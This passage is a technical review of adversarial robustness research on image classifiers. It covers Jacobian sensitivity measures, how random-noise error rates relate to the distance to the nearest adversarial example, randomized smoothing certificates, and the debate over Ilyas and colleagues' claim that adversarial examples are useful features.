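Later work looked for a mechanism in the training process. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) uses geometric complexity, a close relative of the 2018 measure defined as the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian averaged over a dataset. An earlier paper on the same idea, *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021), argues that the optimiser and noise in the images or labels all reduce this quantity, even though it is not an explicit term in the loss. It also suggests that this effect may increase with depth.

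Gamba and colleagues proved a more specific connection. In a layered network, the derivatives with respect to a layer's weights and to its input share a common factor. So if the outputs hardly respond to small changes in the weights, their response to small changes in the image is limited. The limit also depends on the first layer and the size of the images. If training tends to settle where the loss is flat in the weights, it would then make the loss flatter in the input as well.

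The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) offers one argument for why low sensitivity should help on new images. If the weights stay small, a network's Lipschitz constant needn't grow with the number of weights. All such networks then belong to one fixed family of functions with limited steepness, and the size of that family gives a bound on the generalisation error that doesn't get worse as the network grows. For small networks, a bound based on the number of weights is better. The argument depends on large trained networks having a limited Lipschitz constant, and Szegedy and colleagues' calculation for AlexNet shows that the weights alone can give only a weak guarantee of this.

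*A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) also accounts for the margin, which is the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. This solves the rescaling problem in principle, because multiplying the logits by a positive constant scales their slope and margin by the same factor.

### Recent evidence

Researchers still cite the 2018 correlation as established. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), for example, lists it among the evidence that this kind of complexity correlates strongly with generalisation. The figure of 0.116 for convolutional networks is a reason for more caution, and researchers studying related measures have become more sceptical.

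Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures of generalisation are fragile, meaning that a small adjustment to training can change them greatly while barely affecting the network's performance. Their main example is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route through the network. For a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing, reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to at least 100,000, with little effect on test error. They also note that the logits can keep growing after a network has fitted all its training images. That growth would raise the logit Jacobian and, at images the network classifies confidently, lower the softmax Jacobian, much as in the rescaling example.

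The path norm depends on the weights, so its failure isn't direct evidence against a measure of the function the network computes. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a complexity measure based on the network's outputs was more reliable than those based on its weights. They paired each complexity measure with a measure of sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, and the better pairs explained much of the variation in generalisation. They didn't include the input Jacobian among their measures.

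However, Cheng and colleagues also found that sharpness over a sizeable change in the weights often predicted generalisation much better than sharpness over an infinitesimal one. The Jacobian is also an infinitesimal measure, and in tests by Forouzesh and colleagues, actual noise predicted test loss better than the Jacobian did. Cheng and colleagues also warn that penalising a quantity during training can improve a network even if the quantity isn't a reliable way to rank networks. Researchers do penalise the Jacobian norm during training, partly to defend against attacks, but success in doing so wouldn't confirm that the norm correlates with generalisation.

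The link between the Frobenius norm and random noise is more certain because it follows mathematically once the model is approximated as linear. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies it to models that predict how a scene will change after an action. Models trained with Gaussian noise on their images had lower Jacobian norms on every task than models trained without it. Lowering sensitivity to noise this way doesn't necessarily protect a classifier from attack, as the maxout networks trained on random noise showed in 2014.

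## What random noise reveals about the nearest error: studies from 2016 to 2019

Researchers can measure how often random noise fools a network simply by sampling. Finding the smallest perturbation that fools it requires an attack, which gives only an upper limit on that perturbation's size. It would therefore be useful to predict the worst case from the average case. The Jacobian alone isn't enough, because predicting the distance to the decision boundary also requires an assumption about the boundary's shape. The simplest assumption is that the boundary is flat.

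### Distance along a random direction

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how the two are related for networks with nearly flat boundaries.

Suppose an image lies at distance D from a flat boundary and moves in a random direction. Only the part of the movement at right angles to the boundary can bring the image closer to it. In d dimensions, that part is typically about 1/√d of the total, so the image has to travel about √d × D to reach the boundary. For an ImageNet crop, √d is 388. So even when an image is very close to the boundary, a lot of random noise may not push it across.

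The distance along a single random direction can differ a good deal from this rule. If the image may move either way along a random line, the median distance to the boundary is about 1.5√d × D. For one line in twenty, the distance is more than 15√d × D because the line runs almost parallel to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions but free to choose the best perturbation within it. The distance is then about √(d/m) × D, and it varies much less when m is large. On an ImageNet crop, using ten random directions instead of one reduces the factor √(d/m) from 388 to 123. With a random 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the best unrestricted one.

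For a curved boundary, the rule holds only if the bending is slight. The bending at each point is measured by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The smallest radius of these balls over the whole boundary is R. The theorem requires R to be at least about 5(d/m) × D, multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 as m grows. The requirement is strict because a random perturbation travels far sideways, a distance L of about √(d/m) × D. Over that distance, a boundary of radius R bends away by about L²/(2R), which is small compared with D only if R is much larger than (d/m) × D.

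They checked the rule on four networks: two versions of LeNet, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two VGG networks for ImageNet. They estimated distances with a method similar to DeepFool. For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the image's dimensions, the average distance over 1,000 images was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. Individual images varied more, especially on MNIST, where a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight directions.

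This is good evidence for the subspace rule, but the experiment did not test single random directions, for which the theorem requires a much flatter boundary. On ImageNet, R would have to be more than 750,000 times D. Fawzi and colleagues estimated from two-dimensional slices through the boundaries that their networks met the requirement for subspaces with about a thousandth of the input's dimensions.

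The universal perturbation experiments provide a rough check of the rule for single directions. To fool CaffeNet on most images, a random vector had to be about ten times as long as the universal one, or about 150 times as long as a typical DeepFool perturbation. The rule predicts a ratio of a few hundred, which is the right order of magnitude but overestimates the network's tolerance to random noise. One likely reason is that an ImageNet photograph has many boundaries nearby, and a random vector only has to cross one of them.

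In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the analysis to Gaussian noise and to noise drawn from regions of other shapes. They reported that their bounds also accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry can turn an error rate into a distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and count how often the network is wrong. If the boundary is flat and at distance D, only the noise at right angles to it matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels, and the network is wrong when it exceeds D. The error rate is therefore

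p = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(p)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noise vector has length σ√d, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions, its length would be only 0.17, which is less than that distance.

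| Error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |

Reducing a network's error rate under noise moves the boundary away from the original image very slowly. Even a network that misclassified only one in 10¹⁵ noisy images would have an error much closer to the original than the typical noisy image is.

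Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some of them trained on noisy or adversarial images. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and moves the result back within the budget if it goes outside. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise. But each plotted point was the median of 50 images, so the match is weaker evidence about any single image.

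An ImageNet picture of a panda shows how far a single image can depart from the formula. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", so the formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri" only 0.024 away. If that boundary were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". The paper doesn't give the actual rate, so it is unclear whether the network often mislabelled the noisy copies or the indri region was not a half-space.

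Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumption about the boundary. If the error rate under noise is p, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. For a given p, no boundary shape keeps the errors farther away than a flat one. The networks they tested were already near this limit.

The theorem applies to the noisy images, not the original. Suppose a classifier is wrong only at points more than 5.71 from the original CIFAR-10 image. Noise with σ = 0.1 would still cause an error about 1% of the time, because the length of a noise vector varies slightly around 5.54. Most noisy images would be less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the original would be 5.71 away. The claim about unaltered images therefore depends on the measurements and on boundaries being roughly flat in practice.

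### Noise as a test of defences

The formula helps explain why training on noise gave so little protection in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 experiment, where the limit of 0.25 per pixel allowed perturbations with an L2 length of up to 7. Even if training had reduced the error rate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to one in a billion, a flat boundary would have been only 1.5 away, well below the 7 available to the attacker.

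Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to smaller adversarial perturbations, and that adversarial training improved performance on noisy images. But errors on noisy images are hard to eliminate entirely. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

They also tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, such as JPEG compression and random resizing of the image. These defences had made gradients useless to an attacker without moving the errors farther away, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test could have exposed this weakness with little effort. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence report such tests.

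A defence can fail the test and still be useful. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small L-infinity perturbations better than an ordinary one, but its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With random pixels set to black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold its inputs. If a network rounds each pixel to black or white, changes below a certain size have no effect, but larger random changes can flip pixels. The network's decision boundary is far from flat, so the formula doesn't apply.

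The kind of random change matters for photographs as well. Training on noise or on adversarial images made CIFAR-10 networks worse at recognising pictures with severe fog or low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network and 55.3% for the adversarially trained one. Average-case robustness to Gaussian noise therefore doesn't imply average-case robustness to other kinds of change.

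### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) asked whether a small error rate on ordinary data, without any noise, also forces adversarial examples to exist. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first known as *Adversarial Spheres*, they studied an artificial problem for which they could prove an answer. One class consists of random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other of random points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

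A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack still found errors, even though it was restricted to points on the sphere, all of which are valid members of the class. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

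Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness is unavoidable for any classifier with a nonzero error rate. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. This resembles the formula for noise, with 1/√n in place of σ, because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and one in ten million gives 0.23. They trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and wherever they could estimate the error rate, the measured distances were close to this limit.

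One of the designs shows how a classifier can be right on average and wrong in the worst case. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The classifier is perfect only if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was no more than 1 in 10¹¹. (The text and a caption give different figures, and these are the more cautious ones.) At a random point on the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and coefficients that are too high offset others that are too low. An attacker can instead move along the sphere towards a single axis. If that axis has a coefficient of 1.2, the sum approaches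 1.2 and the label changes.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues started a network from a perfect solution and trained it further, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The same network did find a perfect solution when it trained from an ordinary start with unlimited data.

The problem itself is easy. A program that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes no mistakes and tolerates any perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) makes a similar objection by describing a method that learns to classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, from a modest amount of data. This shows that the networks' difficulty came from how they learned and not from the task. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns classifiers that make errors.

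Real images also differ from points on a sphere, which vary equally in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues constructed two imaginary sets of errors for MNIST, each consisting of all the points beyond a flat boundary:

| Errors on MNIST | Share of digits misclassified | Average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, along a direction in which digits vary greatly | 1% | 6.59 |
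| Imaginary, along a direction in which digits hardly vary | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| An ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |

The imaginary classifier has a higher error rate, yet its errors are almost 80 times further away. On MNIST, the test error alone is a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error, and the ordinary network could in principle be much more robust at the same accuracy. The second row also fits Tanay and Griffin's account, in which a boundary tilted along directions of low variation passes close to every image.

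### How errors grow with the budget

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, looked for a regularity that holds across networks and datasets. They defined adversarial error as the accuracy a network loses under an attack with budget ε, and found that for small budgets it follows a power law:

adversarial error ≈ A × ε^B

For the fast gradient sign method, its L2 version and projected gradient descent, B was between 0.9 and 1.3, so doubling the budget roughly doubled the damage. This held for linear models, deep networks, adversarially trained networks and even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. On ImageNet, the law applied to budgets below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 0.2 is less than one brightness step, but at that size the attack already lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points.

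They explain the exponent by the gap between the two highest logits. A small perturbation closes this gap at a roughly constant rate, so an attack with budget ε succeeds on the images whose gap is below some multiple of ε. If the test images' gaps are spread smoothly down to zero, the number of gaps below a small threshold is proportional to the threshold. For example, if 1% of images have a gap below 0.1, about 2% have a gap below 0.2.

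The derivation replaces each image's own rate with an average over the dataset and wrongly treats the logits as independent. It also covers only attacks that in effect aim for the runner-up class. When Cubuk and colleagues used a single step towards the least likely class, B rose to between 1.8 and 2.5. The law fails at large budgets because the error levels off.

The regularity is real, but it explains little about why networks are vulnerable. Almost any smooth distribution of gaps gives an exponent near 1, and random logits produced nearly the same distribution as a trained network. How easily a network is fooled depends on the constant A, which the law does not determine. Cubuk and colleagues tried to improve A by penalising uncertain predictions, which widens the gaps. This helped against white-box attacks but not significantly against attacks transferred from another network. This may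 be because larger logits can widen the gaps and weaken the gradients without moving the boundary.

By the same reasoning, random noise pushes some barely correct images over the boundary but pushes roughly as many barely incorrect ones back. These changes cancel to first order, so accuracy should fall with about the square of the noise level when the noise is small, whereas under attack it falls in proportion to the budget. A network can therefore look safe in a test with very mild noise even though an attack with an equally small budget would noticeably reduce its accuracy.

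### Turning a vote into a guarantee

The studies above use noise to estimate the distance from an image to the nearest error. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use noise to build a classifier whose label provably can't change within a certain distance of the image. They take any base classifier, feed it many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added, and output the class it chooses most often. Others had already proposed this method, called randomized smoothing, but had proved weaker guarantees.

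Suppose the base classifier chooses the winning class with probability p, which is more than one half. The simplest form of their guarantee is that no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner of the vote. If 99% of the noisy copies agree and σ = 0.25, then R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

To prove this, they ask which base classifier would lose votes fastest as the image moves by a perturbation r. The answer is a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to r. For that classifier, the winning class's share of the vote falls from p to

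Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as r is shorter than R. Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. The radius matches the distance that Ford and colleagues calculate for a flat boundary with error rate 1 − p. There a flat boundary is an assumption, or the best case for noisy images, while here it is the worst case for the vote and so gives a guarantee for any network.

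The guarantee is larger if the other votes are divided. With p₁ as the probability of the winning class and p₂ as that of the runner-up, the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With σ = 0.25 and a top class with 70% probability, the simple formula gives a radius of 0.13. If the runner-up has 10%, the full formula gives 0.23. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

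The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the base classifier, which may still have adversarial examples next to the image. It also depends on sampling, because nobody can calculate the exact probabilities for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, they can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image, using 100 copies.

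The method also reduces ordinary accuracy. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, and the base classifier has to train on noisy images to recognise anything in them. These are the results for ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| L2 radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at this radius | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
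| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

At the time, this was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs, but the certified perturbations are small. Spread evenly over an ImageNet crop, an L2 length of 0.5 changes each value by 0.0013, about a third of a brightness step. The panda perturbation of 2014 changed each value by 0.007, for an L2 length of about 2.7.

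### Between the average and the worst

Some researchers have proposed measures between the average over noise, which hides rare errors, and the worst case, which depends on a single perturbation, however rare. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Rice and colleagues introduced in 2021. To compute it, one draws random perturbations from the allowed set, raises the loss for each to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q grows the largest losses dominate.

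Suppose the loss is 0.1 for 99% of perturbations and 5 for the remaining 1%:

| q | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| Infinite | 5 |

Robey and colleagues object that this is hard to compute during training, and that a given value of q has no clear meaning. Their own measure uses a tolerance ρ, the share of perturbations that a classifier may get wrong. With ρ = 1%, an image counts as robustly classified if the classifier is right on at least 99% of the random perturbations. For other losses, the measure is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. In the example above, this value is 0.1 when ρ is 2% and 5 when ρ is 0.5%.

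They argue that adversarial training sacrifices accuracy to handle rare perturbations, and prove that their measure avoids this trade-off in some high-dimensional settings. On CIFAR-10, they tested whether networks correctly classified 99% of the points in an L-infinity ball around each image. Their training method beat every alternative on this test by six percentage points and used much less computation than adversarial training.

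This is a sensible aim if the perturbations come from a faulty camera or bad weather. But an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random, and a 1% tolerance can leave many errors to find. With a flat boundary and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, an image that just meets the 1% standard has an error 0.23 away. For the nearest error to be 5.54 away, the length of a typical CIFAR-10 noise vector, the tolerance would have to be below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰, which is far too small to check by sampling.

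The result also depends on the distribution of the perturbations, since a network that meets the standard for Gaussian noise may fail it for fog. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk when this distribution is unknown.

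## Training on mislabelled adversarial images: Ilyas and colleagues, 2019

The noise studies don't explain why a network is sensitive in some directions, or why separately trained networks share those directions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had suggested that networks share them because they resemble the same linear classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the shared directions contain real information about the label. On this view, networks respond to faint patterns because those patterns help them classify ordinary photographs.

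### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they define two quantities:

usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the smallest y × f(x + r) that any allowed perturbation r can produce

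A robust feature stays positively correlated with the label even after an attacker has weakened that correlation as much as the budget allows. A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker with the same budget can reverse the correlation.

Suppose each "image" is two numbers. The first has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.1. The attacker can move a number by up to 0.2.

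| Input used | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.71 | 0.57 | 84% | 79% |
| Second number | 0.71 | −0.71 | 84% | 16% |

The best classifier uses both numbers and is right 92% of the time. It gives the second number ten times the weight of the first because the second varies little. Tanay and Griffin also attributed adversarial examples to directions in which images hardly vary, but they thought networks used these directions because of overfitting. In this example, the second number predicts the label just as well on new data, so a network that ignored it would lose accuracy.

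Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem, with two Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions. They found that training against an L2 attacker acts as if the data varied more evenly in all directions. In the example, setting the strength parameter in their formula to 0.1 reduces the second weight from 10 times the first to 0.87 times. Accuracy falls from 92% to 86%, but the distance from the centre of each class to the decision boundary grows from 0.20 to 0.82.

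### The relabelling experiment

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and use projected gradient descent to perturb the image towards it, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
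4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the perturbation were spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it would change each pixel value by about two brightness steps, so a picture of a bird perturbed towards "cat" still looks like a bird.

They chose the target labels in two ways. In the random version, an image's visible content is unrelated to its new label. In the fixed version, every image gets the label of the next class in the list, so birds are labelled "cat" and cats are labelled "deer". The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a model that learned this rule would mislabel ordinary images.

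| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because it groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine, and 118 of them are dogs. Unless the test set was balanced, a network could score about 58% by classifying only the dogs correctly.

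The fixed version is more convincing. Every training image labelled "cat" is a bird with a faint perturbation, so the new network can learn to associate "cat" with the bird, the perturbation or both. If it had learned from visible content, it would classify an unaltered test image of a cat as "deer", the label that cats had during training. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, an ordinary cat image would contain nothing like them, and the new network would have no basis for classifying it as "cat". The new network's accuracy of 43.7% therefore means that some of the patterns the attack added to the birds also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

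Ilyas and colleagues also scored the same network against the shifted labels, which it matched only 16.2% of the time. When the visible content and the faint pattern corresponded to different classes, the network had mostly learned the faint pattern. As a control, they made the perturbations by attacking an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as expected if the perturbations contained little useful information.

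### Could visible features have leaked in?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random version. A small perturbation can also strengthen a robust feature slightly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attacker can change by 0.1. Random labels make its correlation with the label zero, but perturbing every image towards its assigned label raises the correlation to 0.1. A network could learn the feature from this small correlation and then use it to classify ordinary images, where it is at full strength. If cats and dogs swap labels, the correlation is −0.9 after the perturbation, so a network that relied on the feature would misclassify ordinary images.

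To measure the leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random version and 6.8% after training on the fixed one. Robust features therefore explain some of the 63.3% accuracy from the random version, and perhaps more than a linear classifier can detect. Goh found no sign that they explain the 43.7% from the fixed version. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is the result for restricted ImageNet.

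### A dataset without the fragile patterns

The companion experiment instead removes the fragile patterns from the data. If these patterns make networks vulnerable, a network trained without them should be more robust, even without adversarial training.

Ilyas and colleagues recorded the activations of the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network for each training image. They then altered an unrelated training image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the first image's label. The features that the adversarially trained network uses therefore match the label, but other features come from the unrelated image and shouldn't predict the label. For comparison, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on both datasets without adversarial training.

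| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on the "robust" dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on the "non-robust" dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset never saw an adversarial example, yet it resisted nearly half of the attacks at the smaller budget. Neither the architecture nor the training method had changed, so they alone can't explain why networks are vulnerable. However, the network lost most of its robustness at the larger budget, so the dataset is far from a substitute for adversarial training.

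### Why attacks would transfer

Two networks trained on the same kind of images will probably learn many of the same useful patterns, including fragile ones. A perturbation that imitates the patterns for "cat" in one network should then affect the other too. A 2017 study by Tramèr and colleagues found that different models have overlapping sets of adversarial directions. Ilyas and colleagues cite this study and attribute the overlap to shared features.

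They tested this by training five architectures on the fixed version of the relabelled data, which was made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that were more accurate on ordinary images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. However, five architectures is a small sample, and general similarity to a ResNet-50 could produce the same correlation.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

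In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with the authors' replies. The introduction, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first and that each reproduced the relabelling result with his own code.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then built adversarial examples for which the experiment fails. His attack pushes the target network f towards a wrong class t while keeping ten other networks on the correct class y:

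minimise loss of f on (x + r, t) + average loss of the ten networks on (x + r, y)

This discourages any pattern that would also push the other networks towards t. He tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network outside the ten, then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment. All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Relabelling: accuracy on true labels | Relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels |
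|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks therefore have adversarial examples of both kinds close to the same images, and the search method determines which kind an attacker finds. Nakkiran allowed large perturbations (up to 8/255 in L-infinity and 2.5 in L2), so the comparison doesn't establish how common each kind is when perturbations are smaller.

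Nakkiran's other example uses data with no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass over the data, the network was robust, so the vulnerability came from overfitting to the wrong labels.

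Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results but replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that removing bugs such as overfitting wouldn't be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because networks would still learn fragile patterns that help on ordinary images. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred nor taught a new network anything, which supports the link between transfer and shared features. They further argued that networks trained on the fixed version learn the faint patterns better than the visible ones, but this depends on the attack. It holds in their own experiment and in Nakkiran's L2 version, but in his L-infinity version networks learned the visible content better, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

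The discussion exposed more problems with the formal definition than with the experiment. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs a similar case by mixing a robust feature with a fragile pattern that predicts nothing, and the mixture still satisfies the definition. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but noted that such mixtures can't explain the 43.7% accuracy. An attack on them would alter only the useless part, and a new network trained on the altered images would fail on ordinary ones.

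Eric Wallace also questioned the interpretation. He showed that networks trained on a model's ordinary mistakes, or on its predictions for unrelated pictures, still do better than chance on the real task. Training on the relabelled dataset might therefore be another way to copy what an old network learned into a new one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that their explanation also relies on copying. If a model links green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new model trained on that mistake will learn the same link. The link helps on real frogs only because frogs often appear against green backgrounds.

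### Are the features useful to other kinds of learning?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help more than one learning method. They trained networks in four ways on robust and non-robust datasets like those in the companion experiment. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used the images alone: contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes added noise. After training with each of these three methods, they trained a linear classifier with labels on the learned representation.

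They divided each accuracy by what the same method achieves on ordinary images. For Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, three of the methods gave these ratios:

| Training images | With labels | Contrastive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust dataset | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.861 |
| Non-robust dataset | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

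The measurements are informative, but the conclusion is too strong. An image in the non-robust dataset mostly looks like the unrelated image it started from. Training without labels strongly favours representing that visible content and does little to preserve a faint pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label well. The low ratios therefore indicate that these methods don't pick up the patterns, which may still carry information.

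Their transfer experiment is a more serious problem for the 2019 account. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. Similar training data is apparently not enough to make two networks share fragile features, and they may also need a similar training objective.

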